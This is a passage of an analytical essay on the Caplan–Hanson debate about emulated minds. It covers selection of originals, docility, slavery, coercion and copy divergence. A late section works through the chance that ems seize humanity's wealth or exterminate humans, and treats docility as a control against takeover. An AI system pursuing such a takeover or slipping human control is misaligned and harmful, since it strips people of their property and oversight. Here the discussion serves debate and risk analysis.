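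Employers might put up with an em's quirks for the same reason. Under the assumptions in *Boost For Being Best*, the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. A clan could therefore waste 2% of its time on a quirk and stay in the lead, but might lose the lead if it wasted 5%. Competition would remove only the habits that reduce productivity too much, and many of the habits that interest social scientists, such as how people mourn or what they find funny, may barely affect it.

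The Hardcover reviewer who wondered about the first volunteers also concluded that if most ems came from a few hundred people, individual peculiarities would matter more than overall trends. This goes too far for society as a whole, because most peculiarities would roughly average out across a few dozen clans of similar size. But it does hold in any occupation that one or two clans dominate.

Caplan raised a related worry about innovation when he checked Hanson's five random pages. Hanson had argued that most innovation among ems would come, as in the past, from many small improvements made during ordinary work. Caplan asked why this pattern wouldn't reverse when the innovators were so alike, and Hanson answered that he had no idea what Caplan was thinking.

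If one engineer in ten had the kind of mind that would notice a certain flaw in a machine, the chance that at least one of 50 unrelated engineers would notice it would be 99.5%. If all 50 were copies of one person, the chance would be 10%, even with a million copies. Ten clans, each copied from a different person, would raise it to 65%.

This partly supports Caplan's argument. Some small improvements would never happen because none of the originals had the right way of thinking. But that is no reason to expect large innovations to take their place, since those depend on unusual minds too. Copies would also work in different places and run into different problems, so they would still find any flaw that was obvious to whoever came across it. Firms could find some of the other improvements by building teams with varied thinking styles, which Hanson expects them to do.

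### What nearly all humans have in common

Hanson answers the selection objection by arguing that people have enough in common for analogies to work across eras, even for ems who are "somewhat more submissive and workaholic" than today's workers. He also thinks that ems would differ from the average human, but that nearly all would be within or close to the range of human variation.

This answer works best for behaviour that almost all humans share. The correlation of −0.2 that cuts a 70% share to about 30% would cut a 99.9% share only to about 98%. So a forecast that ems will get bored, care what their colleagues think of them or prefer some people's company to others' should hold even after a good deal of selection. But a correlation of −0.5 would cut the 99.9% to about 68%, if the bell curve is accurate that far out.

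Psychologists have a similar problem, because they have drawn conclusions about humanity from a narrow group of people. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reported that 96% of the participants in a sample of leading psychology journals, many of them students, came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Henrich and his colleagues called such people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and found that they were often unusual even in traits that psychologists had assumed were universal.

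One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich found in 2000 that students in Los Angeles offered 48% on average, while the Machiguenga, who live by small-scale farming and foraging in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26% and almost never rejected a low offer. Researchers who had tested only students could easily have concluded that humans typically split the money almost evenly.

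Other research is more encouraging for Hanson. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological studies with about 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories. Only about half of the original findings held up, but where the participants came from made little difference. Findings that held up or failed in WEIRD samples mostly did the same in less WEIRD ones.

The two results are consistent if we separate how much people do something from what makes them do more or less of it. Henrich measured how much the players offered, which varied greatly between societies. Most of the studies that Klein's team repeated measured the effect of a change, such as rewording a question, and those effects varied much less. So the argument from copying is probably safer for a forecast such as "ems will make more mistakes at the end of a long shift than at the start" than for one such as "most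 ems will be religious". We can make the first forecast by assuming only that tiredness has the same kind of effect on almost everyone, but for the second we need to know whom employers copied.

*Many Labs 2* can't settle whether a few hand-picked emulated people would behave like typical humans, because its participants weren't chosen for a one-in-8-million ability. They came from many countries, but most were students or people who had signed up online.

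### The most productive people as the comparison group

Hanson also answered the objection by changing which humans' behaviour counts as evidence about ems. In his reply to Caplan's review, he proposed using the few hundred most productive people in the world today. A few days later, he widened the group to include the most productive people in history.

This answer is much better in principle because it accepts the selection objection and corrects for it. If employers would copy people like these, we can look at how these people behave instead of how typical humans do. We wouldn't need to study many of them. If their average on some trait differed from the general population's by one standard deviation, giving a dozen of them a personality test would probably be enough to detect it.

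But hardly anyone has such data. Hanson defended his forecasts with two kinds of evidence. The first was that the most productive people he knows are not at all "robot-like", but the people an economics professor knows are a tiny, unusual sample that includes many other professors. The second was the research he had used in writing the book, many dozens of articles on what correlates with productivity at work. That research mostly covers ordinary workers, so when Hanson concludes that ems would tend to be married, religious, gritty and early risers because productive people are, he is extending its correlations to the far end of the scale, where the Swedish pay data stopped following the trend.

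We couldn't avoid this by studying only the elite and looking for what distinguishes the best of them, because they are all so productive that little variation is left to explain. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity among people in general, the same formulas imply a correlation of about 0.04 among the top 1,000. A researcher would need about 5,900 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and there are only 1,000. Someone who studied only the elite might easily conclude that the trait had nothing to do with their success, even though it had helped them achieve it.

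We also don't know who the most productive people are. We know who is rich, powerful or famous, but that depends partly on luck and status. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, looked up the military test results of men who later ran large Swedish companies. The median chief executive was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, a psychologist's rating of his character, and height. But very few of the men in that top 5% ever ran a large company. Much of the difference between those who did and those who didn't must have come from ambition, connections, choice of industry or luck.

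Luck makes today's elite more ordinary than the people employers would choose if they could measure productivity accurately, so evidence from the elite would lead us to underestimate how unusual ems would be. But people who compete successfully for status may want it more than an employer would like, so the same evidence could lead us to overestimate how ambitious and domineering ems would be. An employer who wanted someone to check leases would have no use for a gift for winning elections, and the best person for that job is probably unknown to the public.

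Caplan also raised his objection about freedom to quit against this group in his reply to Hanson. The objection concerns people's situation rather than who they are, so it would apply even if employers copied exactly the people Hanson has in mind. The Hardcover reviewer also doubted that the narrower group would help much. If productive people have 10% more of some trait than others, and life as an em changes that trait by more than 10%, then we can't predict much about ems from what we know about productive people.

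Age also makes the comparison harder. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, but later ones to be of young people, who are better able to learn. Employers would then be choosing people based on tests and early promise, before they had achieved anything. Billionaires and heads of state are a poor guide to such people, because most promising 20-year-olds become neither.

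A closer match might be the 320 Americans whom Kell, Lubinski and Benbow followed in *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013). Before the age of 13, all had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, and by 38 many held senior posts in business, law, medicine and science. But if employers chose the top 1,000 people in the world, those people would be 800 times rarer than the ones in the study.

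## Whether docile or independent people would be copied

Employers who could choose a thousand people from all of humanity could be as selective about temperament as about talent. Caplan expects them to choose obedient people, but Hanson expects them to choose the most productive, who he thinks are usually independent.

The two economists often conflate docility, diligence and enslavement. Docility is readiness to obey and serve without complaint or a personal agenda, while diligence is a habit of working long and carefully. Enslavement is a condition rather than a trait. Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls the person a slave if someone else owns all three.

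| | Someone who has it without the other two | A forecast that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Diligence | A psychiatrist who writes long essays after work | Ems work 12-hour days |
| Docility | A clerk who does whatever he is told, slowly | Ems don't bargain, quarrel or organise |
| Enslavement | A rebellious galley slave | Humans own everything and ems own nothing |

Caplan's word "robot-like" covers both diligence and docility. But evidence for one trait isn't evidence for the other, and neither trait implies that anybody owns the worker.

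### Caplan's case

On 19 July 2016 Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. Most humans wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be an option.
3. Those barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is poor information about what they can do, especially if owners can select docile people.
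4. Copying solves the information problem. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and hold all later copies to the result.
5. Human control wouldn't loosen later. Treating ems more nicely would cost more as their numbers grew, and ems bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan had explained the third step in June, in his reply to Hanson. An owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of them. Owners who don't know what each slave can do must therefore set easy quotas or offer rewards. Copies of one person all have the same ability, so their owner could set a demanding quota that they can all meet.

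At the end of July Caplan added that owners would also prefer docile slaves because they wouldn't have to spend anything on scaring them into compliance. American slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thinks choosing whom to emulate would get the same result faster. The breakers didn't always succeed. In 1834 Frederick Douglass's owner sent him to one named Edward Covey, who whipped him for months until Douglass fought back. Covey never whipped him again, and four years later Douglass escaped. One failure doesn't tell us how often breaking worked, but it suggests why an owner with a choice would rather start with someone docile.

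The threats in the fourth step are hard to reconcile with the docility in the fifth, because an em that obeys without complaint doesn't need to be threatened with horrible pain. Owners might select for docility first and keep the threats in reserve, but it matters which they mainly rely on. Frightened ems with ordinary personalities would resent their owners, comfort one another and perhaps plot, so much of what Hanson writes about friendship and politics could still apply to them.

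Copying also solves only part of the information problem. An owner who tests 36 copies learns what the average copy can do, with an error of about a sixth of the spread between them, but not why one copy fell short on a particular day. If a copy doing its best meets its quota on 19 days out of 20, it will still miss the quota about 12 times in 250 working days, and each time the owner will have to decide whether to punish what might be bad luck. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, added that such tests are useful only if tasks stay much the same over long periods of the ems' own time.

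The copies in the test would also have a reason to hold back, since a poor result would mean a lower quota for all of them. Each could guess that the others had noticed this too. Caplan's life-or-death incentives might overcome that, particularly if the owner spared only the best performers, but the scheme would then depend on copies betraying one another.

### Whether people would sympathise with ems

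Caplan thinks people stay free largely because others sympathize with them. He agrees that slaves today would earn their owners much more than free workers earn their employers, because a worker's credible threat to quit has "massive distributional effects". But he thinks the United States wouldn't enslave Canada even if it could profit from doing so. He expects humans to have no such sympathy for ems, and to treat them worse than they treat animals and more like video game characters.

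In *Human Seems Low Dimensional*, Hanson answers Caplan with the 2007 survey they had been discussing. About 2,400 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. A single factor, made up of capacities such as pain, fear, desire and joy, accounted for 88% of the variation. A character's score on this factor had a 0.85 correlation with how much people wanted to avoid harming it. Hanson infers that people judge how human something is on roughly one scale, and he expects ems to score high on it. Caplan would be right only if people cared a great deal about what a creature is made of, and the survey found no such factor.

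However, the survey could hardly have found one, because the only machine among the 13 characters was a robot that didn't talk and plead like a person.

On Econlib, Caplan turned down Hanson's offer to bet $10,000 at even odds on the result of a larger survey, partly because he doubts that survey answers predict behaviour. He noted that most people who endorse vegetarianism don't practise it. He instead offered to bet that no country of more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States won't extend the 13th Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Hanson could win the survey bet and Caplan the legal ones, because people can object to a being's mistreatment while the law still lets them own it, as with dogs.

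### Destructive scans and consent

Hanson argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, anyone who agrees to one must expect decent treatment. He pictures these people as high earners who volunteer in a world that forbids slavery. Someone with a good salary and a good life is unlikely to give up both to wake up as a slave.

This argument is strong for the first few ems but much weaker for later ones. Volunteers must rely on other people to keep the terms after the scan. Hanson also expects scans of "the most promising young children" to follow soon, and a young child can't give informed consent to having its brain destroyed. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. If each of a thousand originals independently had a 99% chance of keeping all her copies free, the chance that all of them would succeed would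 be about 1 in 23,000.

Consent doesn't rule out docility either. Another reader of Caplan's post, Matt Cederholm, asked why the makers wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude, since some surely exist. Such people might volunteer gladly, expect and receive kindness, and their ems would still be as docile as Caplan predicts.

### Whether fear would make ems work better

Caplan's main example of productive terror is the Soviet atomic bomb. In his review on Bet On It, he wrote that Stalin's nuclear scientists were powerfully motivated by fear of execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He asked who would think that torture could make the world's few hundred most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he thinks it could, provided they aren't free to quit.

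Caplan cited no history of the project, but the standard one, David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), partly supports him, since fear didn't prevent the physicists from doing first-rate work. Holloway retells a story about the honours given after the first successful test, in August 1949. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, supposedly gave the highest award to the men he would have shot if the test had failed, and the next highest to those he would have sent to prison.

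It is much harder to show that fear made the physics better or faster. The Soviet scientists also had patriotic reasons to work, since their country had just survived a German invasion and its new rival had the bomb. They received cars, country houses and large cash prizes. They also copied the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. Scientists on the American project had taken about three years without a design to copy, and they were free to leave, as Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. But the United States had far more money and industry to spare, so this comparison doesn't settle whether fear helped.

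The Soviet physicists were not especially docile either. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the best of them, wrote to Stalin in 1945 to complain about Beria and left the project. He lost his institute but survived. The Soviet example supports Caplan's view that owners could coerce able people, but not his view that they would look for meek ones.

The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that threats get more effort out of people than rewards do, but also make them careless from anxiety and resentful enough to damage things. He therefore expected slave owners to use pain for work that mainly takes effort, such as mining, and rewards for work that takes care. Slaves in skilled trades could often earn money of their own, and some bought their freedom.

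Caplan instead thinks owners treated artisans better because they couldn't tell how much an artisan could produce, and domestic slaves better because people sympathise with those they see every day. If owners held back from using pain because they lacked information, copying would remove that reason. But if they held back because frightened people do careful work badly, the reason would still apply to ems, since a faithful em would concentrate just as badly when terrified.

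An experiment with rewards suggests that Fenoaltea's explanation is at least partly right. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009) paid MIT students to press keys quickly and to solve problems that involved adding numbers. When the most they could win on a task rose from $30 to $300, the students pressed keys faster but did worse on the adding problems. The threat of torture is very different from the risk of losing a $300 prize, but it probably wouldn't help people add either.

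For simple work, the evidence is better for Caplan. Hanson's *Self-Control Is Slavery* quotes figures that put slave farms in the American South at 28% more productive than free farms there, and 40% more productive than free farms in the North. Enslaved foremen kept gangs of workers to a fixed pace. Economic historians have disputed the productivity figures, partly because they come from a year with an exceptional cotton crop. Some of the extra output also came from making more people work, since two-thirds of the people on plantations worked, compared with one-third of the free population. An owner of ems couldn't gain much this way, because nobody would make an em that didn't work.

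### Hanson's review of slavery, and Hansen's corrections

Hanson reviewed the literature on slavery and distinguished four ways an owner can use a slave. Under full control, the owner dictates the work and enforces it with pain. Under mixed control, which was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs, the slave decides many details and keeps some income. Under debt, the slave chooses where to live and work but owes the owner money. Under ransom, the owner sells the slave's freedom back to the slave or to the slave's friends.

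Hanson thinks full control would be efficient for some em jobs but not for most, because most would be complex. For the rest, he thinks debt "should be good enough", so owners would gain little from slavery. He adds that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, making up about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South.

The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the American figure is wrong. Slaves were as much as 57% of the population in South Carolina, and at least 25% in Tennessee. Hanson had also put the share of slave babies with white fathers at 1–2%, but in one set of interviews with former slaves, up to 10% said their father was white. Hansen also objected to treating indentured servitude as a form of slavery, because he knew of no historian who considers the two equivalent.

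The error about numbers weakens Hanson's case because slaves can be a majority where the work suits slavery, but this doesn't show that they would be a majority in an economy of lawyers and engineers.

Hansen's last correction matters more for ems. The South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. Hanson suggested that Southern owners perhaps failed to turn slaves into debtors because credit markets worked badly, and he lists better credit markets among the things that discourage slavery today. Given the correction, he can't assume that the strong credit markets he expects in the em era would replace slavery with debt. His other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, still stands and agrees with Fenoaltea's.

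### Whether owning ems would pay when wages are low

A reader commenting on Hanson's review made a different argument against slavery. Slave owners profit from the difference between what a slave produces and what it costs to keep her alive. The economist Evsey Domar used this idea in 1970 to explain why slavery and serfdom tend to appear where land is plentiful and free workers are scarce and expensive. Em workers would instead be plentiful and cheap. If a free em earns only 0.1% more than it costs to run, an owner who spends 0.1% of that cost on guarding and watching a slave has no profit left.

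If wages really fall that far, this is a good argument that owners would have much less reason to enslave ems. But they would still have some reason, because an owner can take an em's time as well as its money. An em that has to work 12 hours a day to pay for its hardware has no savings to steal, but if it sleeps for eight hours, it has four hours of leisure. An owner who made it work for those four hours too would get a third more work from the same hardware, unless tiredness or resentment made the em less productive.

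They also weaken Caplan's point about the threat to quit. That threat gives workers a lot of leverage when they are hard to replace, so it gives very little to an em whose employer can replace it with a copy in a moment.

### Personality and performance at work

Hanson replied to Caplan with research on what makes workers productive. There is strong evidence that diligence does. Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones reviewed 92 earlier meta-analyses covering more than 1.1 million people, according to the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*. Conscientiousness had an average correlation of 0.20 with the outcomes they studied, and 98% of its effects were in the direction an employer would want. The effect seems to be weaker in the most demanding jobs, according to EHS Today's *Personality Traits Can Predict Job Performance*.

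Human owners could hardly watch ems that run a thousand times faster than they do, so in one way ems would resemble people who work from home without a supervisor present. Mihails Hazans, an economist at the University of Latvia, studied a 2021 survey of more than 1,700 people who had recently worked from home, and found that the more conscientious ones were more likely to report that they got more done there. This is weak evidence, because they were judging their own productivity.

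Docility isn't one of the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure. Hanson found that they group it under passivity, with words like "submissive" and "pliant". Passive people tend to be neurotic (prone to worry and distress) and, to a lesser degree, agreeable and less open to new ideas. In *Big Five Personality Traits and Performance*, Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick (2022) combined 54 meta-analyses and found that performance correlated at −0.12 with neuroticism, 0.10 with agreeableness and 0.13 with openness. Docile people's agreeableness is therefore a small advantage, while their neuroticism and lower openness are small disadvantages.

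We can roughly estimate the combined effect by supposing that docility has correlations of 0.4 with neuroticism, 0.2 with agreeableness and −0.2 with openness, and affects performance only through them. Its correlation with performance is then about 0.4 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.13, or −0.05. By the selection arithmetic used earlier, the 1,000 most productive people out of 8 billion would be slightly less docile than average, and about 39% would be more docile than the median human. This differs considerably from Caplan's prediction, but the group wouldn't be especially rebellious either.

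Pay is an alternative to supervisors' ratings as a measure of productivity, but it partly depends on how hard people bargain. The World Economic Forum's *How your personality relates to your productivity and salary* (2015) measured productivity itself and found that conscientious and emotionally stable people produced more. That counts against docile workers to the extent that they are anxious. Gensowski (2018) studied people with very high IQs and found that agreeable men earned less. Personality had little visible effect on these men's pay early in their careers but a large effect in their prime, so employers who scanned young people would be choosing before those effects appeared.

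If agreeable people earn less because they don't press for more, an employer might prefer to copy them. A reader of Hanson's 2017 post argued that this difference would hardly matter among ems, because competition would set the wage and an em that held out for more wouldn't get copied.

Caplan has better evidence in research on misbehaviour. Christopher Berry, Deniz Ones and Paul Sackett (2007), in *Interpersonal Deviance, Organizational Deviance, and Their Common Correlates*, found that agreeableness correlated −0.46 with mistreating colleagues and −0.32 with offences against the employer, such as theft and shirking. Both correlations are much stronger than the one between agreeableness and performance. An employer who worried more about sabotage than about quality would want agreeable ems, although agreeable people aren't necessarily submissive.

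For creative work, the evidence favours Hanson. Gregory Feist (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, found that creative people were more ambitious, dominant and hostile than others, and less conventional and conscientious. Employers looking for inventors might therefore copy people who are neither docile nor especially diligent.

### What docility would cost an employer

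Hanson saw productivity as the core of the dispute. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he wrote that Caplan expects competition to turn everyone into docile slaves because that arrangement reliably produces the most. A week later, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, he argued that employers would make docility such a high priority only if ems rebelled often and at great cost. He added that if slaves were that rebellious, or had to be that docile, free workers would be a better choice.

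In 2017 Hanson added an argument based on today's stars. A few actors, musicians, athletes and writers serve the whole world, and audiences and employers can choose them from everyone alive. Employers value docility in these jobs too, but the people who get them aren't extremely docile. This shows that even with a huge pool of candidates, people still have to trade one quality against another when they choose. It is weaker evidence about ems, because stars have to promote themselves to be noticed, and employers can't keep copies of the stars they hire.

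We can estimate the size of the trade-off by assuming that docility and productivity are unrelated, that both follow bell curves, and that employers rank all 8 billion people by a score combining the two. If each step up the bell curve multiplies output by the same amount, and the best person produces four to five times as much as the median, as Hanson estimated, the top 1,000 people would compare as follows.

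| What employers look for | Average docility, in standard deviations above the human average | Output per em |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity only | 0 | 100% |
| Mostly productivity, with a little weight on docility | 1.6 | about 94% |
| Productivity and docility equally | 3.7 | about 70% |

The middle row assumes that the score has a correlation of 0.3 with docility. In that case, about 95% of the originals would be more docile than the median human, and employers would give up only about 6% of output. Employers would accept this loss if disobedience, quarrels and bargaining reduced output by more than that. So Hanson is wrong that only frequent rebellions could make docility worth selecting for.

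But the extreme docility that Caplan describes would reduce output by about 30%, and a firm that insisted on it would lose its business to one that tolerated some talking back. These numbers depend on the far end of the bell curve, where nobody has good data. The general pattern, that output falls only slightly with a little docility but sharply with a lot, should be more reliable.

The price would also vary by job. Past slave markets give a hint of what owners would pay for. Hanson found no data on docility itself, but reported that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for those guaranteed not to run away. Similarly, an owner might want an em that checks leases to be dependable above all, and one that negotiates them to be somewhat more independent.

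### The people Hanson expects instead

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson described ems as people focused on their work who still take breaks, let their minds wander and look after their relationships. He doesn't expect them to be lazy or difficult, and he thinks each of these habits is useful. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who handle colleagues and office politics well. Love and sex can help sustain relationships.

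Hanson's example was Scott Alexander, who had predicted that employers would drug and alter ems until nothing human remained. Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays frequently. Hanson called him "exactly the sort of person an em economy would want many copies of". Alexander is a good example of someone diligent but not docile, since he used his essays to disagree with people, including Hanson.

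But one example can't show that such people are typical, and office politics is a questionable one. Playing politics well helps a worker get ahead of colleagues, but it doesn't always help the firm. An employer choosing whom to copy would want the friendships that make a team work better, but not the intrigue.

According to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson said at the Soho Forum debate that ems would be copies of the very best workers, and Caplan said that we would scan only the most docile. For many jobs these could be the same people, if the employer's idea of the best worker includes not causing trouble.

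### The five random pages

The five-page test is the only attempt by Caplan or Hanson to measure how much of the book depends on docility. Caplan used a random number generator to choose pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He commented on 23 quotations and arrived at "80% wrong", but didn't show how he calculated that figure. Hanson counted about 35 claims on those pages and put the figure at 63%, or 31% without the rejections that assume ems are robot-like.

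Sorting Hanson's count by page shows where those rejections came from.

| Page and subject | Quotations Hanson counted | Caplan rejected | Rejected, by Hanson's count, because ems would be robot-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189, growth and innovation | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 216, cities | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 241, clans and labour markets | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 304, identity | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 336, humans' wealth | 3 | 1 | 0 |

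All six claims that depend on docility came from two pages. If the generator had picked a second page about identity instead of the one about growth, the share could have been 10 in 19 rather than 6 in 19. Even if we treat the 19 quotations as a random sample, the true share for these parts of the book could be from about 15% to 54%. The real uncertainty is larger, because claims on the same page tend to be alike in whether they depend on docility.

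Hanson's 31% is also slightly too low. Caplan accepted the claim on page 336 that ems would leave humans' property alone, but only because he expects ems to be docile. Without that assumption he would have rejected it, which makes 7 rejections out of 19, or 37%. Hanson traced two more rejections to Caplan's belief that ems would be slaves who own nothing. So only four of the original 12 rejections were unrelated to docility or slavery.

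The test measures only how far Caplan agrees with the book, not how accurate the book is. The pattern across pages is more useful. Caplan brought up robot-like ems on all five, but this assumption didn't always lead him to disagree with Hanson. It made him more confident that an em economy would grow faster than ours, and it was only part of his reason for expecting more product variety where Hanson expected less. On the page about how ems see themselves and one another, it led him to reject four of the five claims.

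### The risk that ems would take over

Docility matters to Caplan mainly because it would protect humans. Hanson hopes that ems would let humans live on their investments, as we let retired people live on theirs, because seizing humans' property would threaten the laws and markets that ems also rely on. Caplan replied on Bet On It that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

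If the chance in each generation is $h$, the chance of at least one takeover in $n$ generations is

$$1-(1-h)^n .$$

With $h$ at 0.005, the risk takes about 100 generations to reach 40%. At a thousand times human speed, ems live through 1,000 years in a calendar year. That is only 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives a risk of 18%. For the risk to reach 40% in a calendar year, generations would have to last ten years, or ems would have to run about 2,500 times as fast as humans.

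The calculation also assumes that each generation has the same chance of taking over, however many generations have already lived in peace. This is doubtful because the same thousand or so people might be copied to fill every generation, and if they had left humans alone 50 times, they would probably do so again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ems are the sort of people who have a 5% chance of taking over in each generation, and a 90% chance that they never would. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the total risk over 100 generations is only about 10%.

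Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the error goes the other way because the risk would rise. Within a few generations, he says, ems would develop a separate identity and their own social networks, while humans would contribute nothing to the economy. If the chance rose steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% per generation over 100 generations, the total risk would be about 63%.

Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic, but answered that "a reasonable hope" isn't a guarantee and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covers. Caplan reported that at the Soho Forum Hanson put the chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30%. A 30% risk over 100 generations is 0.36% per generation, so the two men were not far apart on how dangerous independent ems would be.

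Caplan isn't worried, because he doesn't expect ems to be independent. He thinks that if employers copied only docile people, humans would stay in charge of business and politics however many generations passed. But to keep the total risk over 100 generations down to 1%, docility would have to cut the risk in each generation to at most about 1 in 10,000, one-fiftieth of the figure Caplan started from.

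Docility would also have to extend to the em managers who give the daily orders, but employers would want managers who can act on their own initiative. A docile workforce might obey an ambitious manager as readily as it obeyed its human owners.

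## Changes made to emulated minds after copying

The individual inference also fails if an em changes so much after copying that it no longer behaves as its original would have. Four processes could change it, and the table shows how each might affect the clan of the contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay.

| Process | Example | Effect on the clan | Whether restoring a saved copy undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
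| Divergence through experience | One copy spends ten years on leases and another on divorces | Copies grow less like the original and less like each other | Yes, but the copy loses what it learned |
| Selection among copies | An employer keeps copying the version that complains least | One version becomes typical | Only if the employer goes back to copying other versions |
| Training by repeated trial | A thousand copies take different courses, and the best becomes the model for the rest | The whole clan moves in the direction the employer wants | Yes, but the clan loses the training |
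| Direct tweaks | A programmer dulls the lawyer's interest in art | Ems may respond in ways the original never did | Yes, if someone kept an unaltered copy |

Suppose that a fraction $s_v$ of the clan belongs to version $v$ of the lawyer, and that this version has a chance $q_v$ of doing X. The chance for a randomly chosen member of the clan is then

$$q = \sum_v s_v q_v .$$

Divergence, training and tweaks change $q_v$, the behaviour of particular versions. Selection changes only $s_v$, so the clan's typical behaviour can shift even if no individual em behaves differently.

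### How fast copies diverge

Research on human personality gives a rough idea of how quickly two copies would diverge. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies in 2000 and found that the trait scores of people aged 50 to 70 had a correlation of about 0.74 with their scores about seven years later. If two copies of the lawyer each changed that much, in unrelated ways, their scores after seven years would have a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.65, depending on how much of the change is really test error. The correlation for identical twins is about 0.5, so the copies would still be slightly more alike than twins. At a thousand times human speed, those seven years would take two and a half days.

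Most ems would be spurs, short-lived copies that wouldn't have time to change much themselves. But a spur would inherit any changes that had already happened to the em it was copied from. If an em had grown impatient over thirty years of checking leases, the thousands of spurs copied from it would start out impatient too.

Some changes would affect nearly all long-lived ems in the same way, so they wouldn't average out. Hanson expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, because productivity peaks late. He expects them to resemble older people today, who are more trusting and composed than the young and commit fewer crimes. A forecaster can allow for this by comparing ems with older people, but no human has lived long enough to show how an em with 150 years of memories would behave. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that an em's useful career would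 last about a century, but in his summary of the book he allows a few centuries before a mind becomes too inflexible to compete.

### Restoring a saved copy

An employer can prevent nearly all of this drift. Hanson estimates ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time. The lawyer's employer could therefore keep one saved version, start a fresh copy from it each morning and end that copy each night.

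If a year of experience typically moves a trait by 0.2 standard deviations, about the rate in the personality studies, and the changes in different years are unrelated, the total change grows with the square root of time. An em that ran for a century would typically move by 2 standard deviations, though this estimate is probably too high because people's temperaments tend to return to their usual level. A copy that the employer replaced every day would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, however many centuries this continued.

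The drawback is that the lawyer would never learn anything. James Oswald, a reader of Caplan's review, asked why anyone would leave an em running once it had finished a task, such as inventing a recipe. Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. So the employer would probably let the saved version gain experience now and then. If that version gained experience for one year in every ten, it would typically drift by about 0.6 standard deviations in a century, much less than 2 but enough to notice.

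### Selection and the evolution of values

Suppose 1% of the lawyer's copies are a version that is keener on being copied, and this version's numbers grow 10% more each subjective month than the rest. It will make up half the clan after about 48 subjective months, or a day and a half on the calendar. A human family with the same advantage in each generation would need about 1,200 years to grow from 1% of a population to half.

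Hanson based much of his 1994 argument on how much faster selection could act on emulated minds, or ems, than on humans. He thought Darwinian selection could still change what humans want, citing the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. But he argued that the world now changes faster than people can have babies. Ems could multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware, and a copy would share its parent's values much more reliably than a child does.

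Hanson expected selection to favour ems whose values made their line of copies richest in the long run, because money buys more copies. Ems who were reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population. Ems who copied themselves just for company would multiply at first, but they would end up poorer and eventually fewer. Leisure would survive only as far as it paid for itself. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change, although children would be a poor investment.

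So Hanson expected copying to change what ems want. He repeated the point in a debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). He said governments could keep wages up by preventing most ems from existing, but to avoid Darwinian selection they would also have to severely limit how many copies anyone could make of each person.

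But reliable copying also slows selection, because selection depends on differences between minds. At first, the originals differ from one another in many ways. Once a few clans have won most of the jobs, further change depends on differences within a clan, and perfect copies that start from the same saved state every morning have almost none.

### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how employers could create such differences deliberately. The simplest method makes use of an em's changing moods, as in Alexander's surgeon example. An employer finds the moment when an em was working best, starts a copy from that moment for each short task, and deletes the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour.

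Nobody has altered the lawyer's mind in this case, but her ems would experience only her best morning. Someone who predicted their behavior from how she acted over a whole year, including the evenings when she was fed up and refused extra work, would overestimate how often they refuse.

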